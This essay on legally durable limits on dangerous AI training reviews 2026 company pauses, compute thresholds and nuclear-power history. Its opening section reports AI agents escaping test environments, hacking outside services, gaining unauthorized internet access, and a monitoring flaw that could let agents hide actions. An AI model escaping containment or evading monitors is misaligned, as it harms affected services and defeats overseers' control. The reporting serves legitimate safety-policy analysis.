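# Lasting limits on dangerous AI training that keep public support for other AI

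## What is to be restricted, what is to be kept, and how such limits fail

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the world's most capable AI models, several times stopped part of their training of new models while they kept selling existing ones. The stops were voluntary and short. Several proposals would use the law to restrict the most dangerous training for years or decades, chiefly to prevent superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task), while leaving ordinary AI in use. Scientists and governments have tried roughly similar limits before, on recombinant DNA, human embryos and dangerous pathogens, among other things, with very uneven results.

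Current AI models are huge sets of numbers called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and other data. This gives the model most of its general ability. Developers then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work, which is what customers of ChatGPT or Claude pay for. Training and inference overlap somewhat, because RL has to run the model to produce the attempts it scores.

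### The pauses of 2026

In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's first pause followed, as described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company began by halting inference in its research clusters wherever a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of the time) could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also suspended RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Fortune reported that other research and work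 on customer products did too.

OpenAI lifted the two-week pause after hardening its research environments and widening its monitoring. It now required stronger isolation for machines that run model-written code, and automatic monitoring of all tool-using RL above a set level of capability. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. On 18 August, many workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model that the company thought might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks, were still waiting for clearance.

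The new arrangements had a gap. In September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal inference of its frontier models. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company described all this on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. A day earlier, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review, including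 one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Customers were hardly involved in any of this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes research settings, where a model may not yet have finished its safety training, from settings where customers use released models.

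Anthropic's summer pause is harder to date because it ended in stages. The company had disclosed on 30 July that Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, had got into real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment; Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three such incidents. The company stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most RL had resumed by the start of September, but OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted that some high-risk environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring tools.

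On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next generation of models. No incident prompted the delay. The company had decided that these models needed a higher standard of security and alignment (roughly, behaving as their developers intend) than it could then meet, according to the key passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Anthropic said it would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. This is a rudimentary relaxation condition, meaning one that loosens a limit once somebody meets it, and Anthropic itself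 decides whether it has met it.

The November measures also went slightly beyond training. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public and introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to build its successor. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributed the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. That is the outlet's interpretation, not an admission by Anthropic, but it is plausible because the company had listed its shares eleven days earlier.

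The pauses worked well as trials of a narrow limit, which is unsurprising because a company that stops its own training has a strong commercial reason to keep the limit narrow and its products on sale. A legislature acting for a frightened public doesn't automatically have such a reason.

They are much weaker evidence of whether a limit can last. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause and argued that what matters is whether laboratories, by choice or under compulsion, give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that nothing guaranteed this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called in Fortune (2026) for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The companies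 partly agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to set speed limits for the whole industry.

Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangers. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and the company removed it in February 2026 because of competition. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge had always been weaker than many people thought, because the policy allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. Yet the company voluntarily paused some of its training twice in 2026. Perhaps the pledge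 mattered less than people supposed, or perhaps the pauses stayed short because no commitment backed them. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a company is extremely unlikely to pause voluntarily for a year.

### What existing law does with the size of a training run

A law that restricts dangerous training needs some way to pick it out, and the usual choice is a compute threshold: an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or a ban applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. By a standard approximation, training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens (fragments of words) takes about

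$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Running the same model afterwards costs about $2N$ operations for each token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes $2 \times 10^{14}$, and the company would have to serve some 45 billion such answers before it had spent as much on inference as on training. Training of this kind is a rare and very large event in a few buildings, which is most of the reason why people who want to regulate AI reach for it.

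The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may argue that its model is an exception. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and RL. Developers above that threshold must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

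Neither law forbids training runs, however large. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but only after the model has been trained. The thresholds determine which developers have legal duties. Proposed bans on large training runs would use a similar threshold to prohibit any training above it, so much more would depend on where the threshold is set.

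How well the number tracks the danger is debatable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that frontier AI laws are largely based on the assumption that bigger pretraining makes AI more capable, while companies were turning to inference-time reasoning, in which a finished model computes for longer before it answers. His suggestion that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" looks too strong in hindsight, since Anthropic still thought at the end of 2026 that its next pretraining run was worth delaying for safety reasons. His underlying worry has held up better, as OpenAI's two pauses were about RL and inference with tools. If a modest pretraining run followed by a lot of RL or inference can produce the forbidden capability, a ceiling that counts only pretraining may fail to prevent it even if everyone obeys the ceiling.

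### Durability, narrowness and spillover

The first of two tests for any limit of this kind is durability, which means that the limit stays in force, and people obey it, for as long as the danger lasts. A limit has not failed if it ends because the danger has passed or because somebody has found a safe way to do the work, so a moratorium (a halt declared to be temporary) may be durable if it ends at the right moment. OpenAI's August pause is a doubtful case by this standard, given what happened in September.

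A limit is narrow if it restricts only the dangerous activity, both in law and in practice. A statute can be narrow on paper but broad in its effects. Suppose a country bans training runs above some enormous size. Its hospitals might then stop buying software that reads X-rays, even though the law still allows it, because patients and insurers have come to equate anything called AI with what was banned.

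Spillover is the spread of fear, opposition or rules from the dangerous part of a technology to the rest of it. It can make a limit too broad, but a legislature can also draft a limit too broadly from the start, even without spillover.

The tests conflict, which makes the subject hard. A limit that costs powerful people money needs supporters who stay interested for decades. Fear is a good way to keep people interested, but they do not fear a number of FLOP. A limit based on broad alarm about AI may last, but it may also spread to AI it was not meant to cover. If the limit depends on a technical distinction that only specialists follow, it may stay as narrow as its drafters wanted, but somebody may eventually repeal it with hardly anyone noticing.

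### Why fear of one part may reach the rest

Psychologists have an explanation for how spillover can arise within one person's judgement. The riskier a technology seems to people, the less useful it tends to seem, even though risky activities often survive because they are useful. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000) proposed that both judgements come from a single quick feeling that the thing is good or bad. They called this the affect heuristic and tested it in two experiments.

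In one experiment, some people rated the risks and benefits of a range of activities and technologies under time pressure, and others did so without it. Time pressure leaves less room for analysis, so if feeling drives the pattern, the pattern should be stronger under pressure. The ratings of risk and benefit did run more strongly in opposite directions among those who were rushed. The other experiment gives more direct evidence of spillover. Participants read a short text that described either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low. They rated both risks and benefits before and after reading. On average, the rating for the side the text left out also changed in the direction that feeling would predict. For example, people who read that the risks were high then rated the benefits lower.

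The second experiment's results may reflect inference rather than feeling. People who learn that a technology is very useful might reason that engineers and regulators have had good cause to make it safe. The time-pressure result is evidence against this being the full explanation. A bigger reservation is that participants gave ratings on a scale shortly after reading a paragraph, and such ratings may not predict votes or laws.

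For AI, the finding directly predicts only one kind of spillover, in which alarm about a thing lowers people's opinion of that same thing's usefulness. Whether alarm about frontier training also lowers their opinion of a translation app depends on whether they see the two as the same kind of thing, and calling both "AI" probably makes that much more likely. Gas and nuclear power both make electricity, but few people transfer their feelings about reactors to gas boilers.

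The other account is about institutions. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why events with small physical consequences sometimes have enormous social ones. In their framework, news of a hazard passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and circles of friends. Each selects, simplifies and interprets the news, and may make the hazard seem larger or smaller. People and organisations then act on what reaches them. Some stop buying or protest, and others sue or write rules. The effects of those actions spread from the people directly hurt to the company, then to its industry, and sometimes to other technologies that merely resemble the first. An accident has a particularly strong effect when people find the technology new and poorly understood, because they take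 the accident as a sign of worse to come.

This is more a framework than a theory, because it is hard to say what observation would refute it, but some of its parts can be tested. In a follow-up study, Renn, Burns, Kasperson and colleagues (1992) examined 128 hazard events and found that public reactions tracked how many people had been exposed more closely than how much harm had been done. If the same holds for AI, that is a problem for a narrow limit, because nearly everybody in a rich country is now exposed to AI. The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised a different objection in a 1988 commentary, that the amplifier metaphor suggests there is a true signal which society then distorts. The radiation dose from a reactor accident can at least be estimated, but there is no agreed estimate of the risk from superintelligence, so nobody can say whether public alarm amplifies that risk or still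 understates it. Spillover therefore describes where fear and rules spread, and somebody who opposes AI in general for their own reasons may not be mistaken.

Different evidence would support each account. If the affect heuristic is at work, people's estimates of the benefits should fall as their fear rises, even when nobody has mentioned benefits. If amplification is at work, researchers should be able to trace who spread the alarm from one part of the technology to the next, and which agency or parliament acted on it.

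### Learning from remembered cases

Five earlier restrictions resemble a limit on AI training closely enough to compare: those on nuclear power, recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops, embryo research and experiments on dangerous pathogens. In each case, people feared grave harm from some part of a technology, somebody imposed a limit, and enough years have passed to see what became of the limit and of the technology's valuable remaining uses. The five are not a random sample, since all are famous, most of the evidence comes from rich democracies, and four belong to biology, where the same institutions and sometimes the same scientists drew on one episode when they handled the next. They can show how limits lapse or spread, but not how likely the next one is to do so.

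*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the law and technology scholar Matthijs Maas, gathers dozens of examples of abandoned or delayed technologies. Japan's Tokugawa rulers, for example, suppressed firearms for about 250 years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust", and states dropped most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Inventors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

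Maas's main point is that people who reason from the cases they remember will underestimate how common restraint has been, because dangerous weapons that were built and arms control that failed are easier to remember than weapons that nobody built. They will also be tempted to explain away the cases of restraint they do find, by supposing that the technology would never have worked and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it.

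That is a fair warning against pessimism, but his list is biased because it collects instances of restraint without counting failed attempts, so it yields no success rate. Maas grants that some sponsors dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable or too expensive, and that motives are difficult to recover. He also did not find the record encouraging for AI. Single countries had tended to show restraint where the technology took a long time to develop and offered no profit along the way, where one institution controlled all the work, or where the public was averse. He judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI. He was writing in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and his remark about public aversion has become outdated faster than the rest.

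The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which people turned down a technology they had strong reasons to want. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It estimates the value forgone at billions to trillions of dollars a year for the first two, and at trillions in total for the trials during the Covid pandemic alone. A longer list of "plausible" cases includes genetically modified crops, the genetic engineering of humans, airships and fracking, but nobody at AI Impacts had investigated these, so they should not count as findings.

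AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons, and calls some of them very speculative. It attributes much of the restraint to social norms, particularly those that backed enforceable rules. For nuclear power and for the trials, though, public anger at a particular practice turned opinion against a broad category of technology. Opponents still cite the memorable disasters decades later, but the paper could not determine whether those events caused the opposition or are just good examples for it. The same uncertainty applies to every account of amplification. The largest doubt is how strong the temptation was. Much of the forgone value would have gone to society at large and little of it to any company that might have acted, so the restraint may have been easier than the sums suggest, whereas AI companies expect to capture a great deal of the value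 of AI.

The group observed that when countries stopped building reactors, they also stopped learning how to build them cheaply and safely, which slowed development for decades. A limit on AI training that deliberately leaves ordinary AI in use loses this slowing effect, and the author was unsure whether using demonstrably safe systems would itself yield the advances needed for dangerous ones. The group also observed that limits differ in how much failure they can tolerate. To somebody who fears nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as worrying as one, so a rule that stops most plants removes most of the worry. But if a single AI system can endanger the whole world, the danger remains until the rule stops every such system.

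## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

People who warn that safety rules can stop a useful technology usually point to nuclear power. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng uses it as a warning for AI. He writes that oil companies worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy, that exaggerated safety worries then stifled it, and that millions of people died early from air pollution as a result. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

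In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, though very little radiation escaped. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. American utilities ordered no reactors for almost thirty years after 1978, and Germany decided within months of Fukushima to close all its power reactors. Both countries restricted nuclear power broadly rather than setting a narrow limit. The United States made reactors harder to build through many separate rules but never banned them, while Germany banned nuclear power stations regardless of how safe each one was.

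### American orders and cancellations

These counts come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
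| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Utilities cancelled another 23 reactors between 1983 and 1995, bringing the total to 124 of the 259 ever ordered. They had cancelled 53 of those 124 before 1979. Orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, so the accident at Three Mile Island can't have caused the collapse. Even Jack Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, says the American industry was dead before the accident because its plants already cost too much.

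Utilities kept finishing plants after the Three Mile Island accident. Between 1980 and 1996, 51 reactors received full-power licences, well over a third of all the reactors that had received one by then. Nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990, and its share of American electricity rose from 11% to 19%.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) puts most of the blame on economics. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered plants expecting that to continue. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to about 3%. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. By 1975 the margin was 35%, and it stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984. Much of the power from the reactors on order would therefore have had no buyers. Builders had also started work with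 as little as 10% of the design complete, trusting that bigger plants would be cheaper per unit of power. Then a 1978 law opened electricity generation to competition, which moved the risk of cost overruns from utilities' customers to investors.

Koomey and Hultman also list interest rates, which peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. Those rates surely hurt utilities with half-built plants and may explain many of the later cancellations. Rates had also been high in 1974, but the peak came too late to explain the collapse in orders, and slower demand fits the timing much better.

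The accident came too late to have caused the drop in reactor orders, but safety rules may have contributed, because they had begun to tighten years earlier. In 1971 a federal court made the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, carry out full environmental reviews of new reactors, and standards for pouring concrete and testing steel grew more detailed through the decade. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after the accident, reported that safety and environmental concerns had stretched the average time to build a plant from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. A utility that was unsure about demand in 1975 might have been willing to risk a seven-year project but not a twelve-year one.

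### What the safety rules cost

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the construction costs of 107 American reactors. They used the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if builders finished it in one night, so it leaves out interest altogether. In many industries the cost of a unit falls as the total number built grows, roughly as

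$$C = a x^{-b},$$

where $x$ is cumulative production and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of production then multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, normally a number below 1. For American reactors it was about 2.15. Costs rose even within each of the four most common standard designs, and the first plant of a design was usually the cheapest. Since these figures exclude interest, dear borrowing can't explain them directly.

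Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase for one standard plant, although the reactor design stayed the same. In 1988, a government cost database listed several reasons: safety rules had multiplied, designers had reacted hastily to them, and crews had to redo work when new requirements changed a half-built plant, which also damaged morale.

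To estimate how much safety rules contributed to rising costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attribute roughly 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety procedures and inspectors interfering with work on site. Much of the rest came from design changes and from falling productivity that they could not tie directly to regulation. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because bad management left them waiting for tools and materials or had several crews trying to work in the same place.

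The 30% estimate covers only one building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant, and it may understate what safety cost. The steel shell in the newest design is five times as thick as in 1987, because the design lets natural air flow cool the reactor with less help from operators. The estimate counts this change as research and development, although safety was among its aims. The rate at which crews installed steel and concrete also dropped abruptly between 1979 and 1980, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was demanding more documentation and placing its own inspectors on site. The Three Mile Island accident probably made plants then under construction considerably more expensive, although orders had already collapsed.

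Critics blame one American rule above all, which requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal maximums. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, which implies that every reduction does some good. Builders therefore can't stop at a fixed limit. They must judge whether the next reduction is reasonable, and the answer changes with technology and cost. If engineers find a cheaper way to shield a pipe, shielding that was unreasonable last year may be required this year. Critics add that if reactors ever became much cheaper than coal plants, regulators could treat the savings as money available for more safety, and nuclear power would never keep its cost advantage.

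In practice, the rule has been subject to some cost limits. In 1975 the NRC set a threshold for reducing routine releases from reactors, requiring operators to add equipment if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it avoided (a person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person). Since the 1980s the NRC has also had to justify the cost of most new requirements for existing plants, except those it considers necessary for adequate protection. ALARA mainly governs doses from ordinary operation, whereas much of the extra concrete and inspection served to prevent or contain accidents and came from other rules. The breakdown by Eash-Gates and colleagues has no separate entry for ALARA, so it can't show that this rule alone made reactors too expensive to compete. It is still reasonable to worry about the rule's form, because an open-ended standard can widen a limit without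 a vote.

Safety rules can also give opponents a way to obstruct a project. After 1979 the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each plant. William Lanouette wrote in 1985 that the Shoreham reactor on Long Island had taken 12 years and $4.2 billion. But the county refused to take part in any evacuation plan because it believed nobody could evacuate the area safely. Shoreham received its full-power licence in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted.

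Evidence from other countries suggests that neither the accident nor American regulators fully explain the rising costs and delays. Koomey and Hultman point out that France, Germany and Britain had both without an accident like Three Mile Island. But Eash-Gates and colleagues cite earlier research that found stable costs in Japan from 1980 to 2011, and savings in France when the same firm built the same model several times. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, though independently verified figures for their costs are scarce. So reactors can become more expensive without a national scare, but they don't have to as builders gain experience. Repeating a design under steady policy seems to help a lot, and fear may do some of its harm by making policy unsteady.

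### A frightened public?

American polls changed less after Three Mile Island than is usually believed. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reviewed more than forty of them in 1980. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just afterwards. Their lead grew to 19 points by August 1979, disappeared twice in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980.

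Most people wanted safer reactors more than they wanted reactors closed. In a Cambridge Reports poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, only 23% thought all nuclear plants should close, while 60% disagreed. Yet between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until the safety questions had been answered. This moratorium in effect came with a condition for lifting it, and a large majority apparently distinguished it from a permanent ban. However, Resources for the Future found that opposition to new plants could shift by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance about safety the poll question included.

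Local nuclear plants were already unpopular before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident didn't cause that opposition. In October 1978, five months earlier, a Harris poll found that 56% of respondents opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% favoured one. This was the first strong majority against local plants. When another poll repeated the question just after the accident, the results were almost the same.

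National opposition strengthened later. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) reports that in March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants and 26% were in favour. An Associated Press poll that year asked about the use of nuclear energy, without mentioning new plants, and found 45% in support, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. People often tolerate existing plants while opposing new ones.

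Ann Bisconti, a pollster who has long worked with the nuclear industry, notes in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021) that support for new plants took three years to drop after the Three Mile Island accident. She thinks the perceived need for new plants explains this delay better than fear does. In 1979 the country was in an energy crisis, and by 1982 hardly anyone thought it needed more power stations. Her work with the industry gives her a motive to play down fear, but the surplus of generating capacity in those years supports her explanation.

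Others give the news media a larger role. In *Nuclear Power* (1983), Cohen and Lichter argued that activists, worried citizens and journalists had taken decisions about reactors away from experts, most of whom still supported nuclear energy. The sociologist Alan Mazur, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), held that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of coverage. The theory of social amplification would predict this. But editors also run more stories about a subject when readers are already worried about it, so the correlation doesn't show whether the coverage or the opposition came first.

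### Bombs and oil companies

Fear of nuclear weapons probably did spread to reactors. In the 1980s, communications experts told the industry that its biggest problem was people's association of nuclear energy with the bomb. In 50 interviews just after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, Bisconti tested the reply that the fuel in American plants cannot explode. Most participants refused to believe it, although a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. The sample was small, but this message failed badly while others, such as those about containment buildings, did well.

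The association between nuclear power and nuclear weapons also had a factual basis. The equipment that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and reprocessing spent fuel yields plutonium. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. According to Brookings (2016), India's success strengthened the resolve of people who saw reactors and weapons as directly related, despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the industry's assurances that no state had obtained a weapon by diverting material from a commercial plant. People who opposed reactors for this reason may have misjudged the size of the risk, but they were not simply confusing nuclear power with nuclear weapons.

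Nobody has established how much of the opposition to nuclear power was due to nuclear weapons. Rosa told IEEE Spectrum that much of the growth in opposition to new plants in the early 1980s coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. But in a 2001 article he wrote that Chernobyl had crystallised opposition. The missiles arrived in the same years that American utilities had too much capacity and energy dropped off the political agenda, so the polls can't separate these causes. The connection is easier to trace in West Germany, where the Green party, founded in 1980, drew on both the movement against nuclear power and the peace movement. The party later helped write the law that closed the reactors.

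Ng's claim about oil companies has much less support, and he cites no source for it. Robert O. Anderson, head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, gave money that helped start Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that went on to oppose nuclear power. But this was one man's gift to a group with many causes, and it doesn't show that he wanted to stop reactors. Oil companies had also invested in nuclear power. Exxon made reactor fuel, Gulf Oil part-owned a reactor developer, and Kerr-McGee mined uranium. In more recent decades, some fossil fuel companies have lobbied against support for competing nuclear plants. But the bomb, a meltdown and local majorities against reactors explain the fear quite well without a campaign by oil companies.

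Ng's figure of millions of deaths also looks high. AI Impacts estimates that countries that turned down nuclear power could have saved roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by using it. Over the six decades since the earliest cancellation it lists, that comes to 60,000 to 600,000 lives. The estimate is rough and covers only some countries. A figure in the millions would require reactors to have replaced coal on a much larger scale, which is possible in principle but depends on reactors staying cheap.

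### Germany's two reversals

In Germany, fear changed the law more directly, though less suddenly than people remember. In 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. A 2002 law banned new power reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity to produce before it closed, equivalent to about 32 years of operation. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government kept the phase-out in principle but extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

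Fukushima came less than five months later. Within days Merkel ordered a three-month shutdown of the seven oldest reactors. They never restarted, and neither did an eighth that was already out of service. That summer parliament voted by a huge majority to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. No new technical finding about German plants prompted the decision. The government's Reactor Safety Commission had reviewed them in the spring and found no reason to close them immediately, while a separate ethics commission recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens had taken control of Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, in a state election.

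In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries, the German government let the last three reactors run past the deadline. They closed on 15 April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, about six in ten Germans thought the exit was wrong. The limit outlasted majority support partly because the operators had spent a decade preparing to close and no longer had the fuel or staff for a long extension. The ban did not cover all nuclear work, so Germany went on enriching uranium at Gronau and making reactor fuel at Lingen for export, and its hospitals kept using radioactive materials.

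*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) is the best-known estimate of what the closures cost. It used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the plants would have run without the closures, then put a price on the difference from what actually happened, including the deaths from extra air pollution. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quoted its figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year.

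In the journal version of the paper, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) changed the cost estimate to a range of €3 to €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths. The estimate of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier version, so it shouldn't be combined with this range. Nobody can count these deaths individually, and the result depends on what Germany would have done if the reactors had stayed open. It might have built fewer wind farms, for instance.

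Even at the low end, the authors conclude that a government would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident for the closures to look worthwhile. They suspect behavioural biases played a part, which fits the affect heuristic. A meltdown is frightening and easy to picture, whereas nobody can identify the people whose lives are shortened by soot from a coal plant. Consumers also paid higher electricity prices, while most electricity producers earned more, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. The phase-out is the best evidence for Ng's general warning, although closing working reactors is a different decision from requiring new ones to be safer.

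### The recovery

American support has fallen and recovered twice. In Gallup's series, which began in 1994, support for using nuclear energy reached a record 62% in 2010, and a majority still favoured it in 2012, a year after Fukushima. Common Dreams (2016) reported that support had dropped to 44% by 2016 and that 54% were opposed, the first majority against nuclear energy in the series. Gallup (2019) found support and opposition equal at 49%. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* put support at 61% in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that the share who favour building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with similar gains in both parties.

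Support for nuclear power was lowest five years after Fukushima, when natural gas was cheap, which fits an explanation based on energy need better than one based on fear. A survey by Bisconti Research (2026) also fits the need explanation better, since it found that people favour nuclear energy more strongly when they think energy is a more serious problem. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, while cost remains a primary concern.

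Opposition to a nearby plant has faded more slowly. In Gallup (2026), 45% favoured a nuclear plant in their area and 53% opposed one, compared with 34% and 63% in 2001. Even so, Americans are now more willing to accept a local nuclear plant than a local AI data centre, which seven in ten oppose, according to Gallup.

Spillover therefore isn't permanent, but it can last for decades, and the law changes more slowly than public opinion. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to expand nuclear power. One told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. It also asked the NRC to consider fixed radiation limits, which would supply the stopping point that critics say ALARA lacks. The final rules were due in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether they will make reactors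 cheaper or less safe. Former heads of the commission have warned that White House pressure threatens its independence, and an accident under weakened rules could again lead to public opposition and stricter regulation.

Faster licensing would not solve the construction problem. The Vogtle plant in Georgia had its licence long before Eash-Gates and colleagues wrote, yet by then the estimated price of its two new reactors had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. Crews there and at a similar project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines.

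Three Mile Island had a second reactor, which the accident did not damage. It restarted in 1985 and closed in 2019, 15 years before its licence ran out, according to Physics Today. Cheap gas had made it unprofitable. In 2024 its owner agreed to reopen it to supply electricity for Microsoft's data centers.

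## Recombinant DNA research after the 1974 moratorium

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting genes out of one organism and joining them to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes whenever it divides. In 1974 some of the people who had just developed the technique asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with it. This limit was narrow from the start, unlike the restrictions on nuclear power, and American officials loosened most of it within a few years because the danger looked small.

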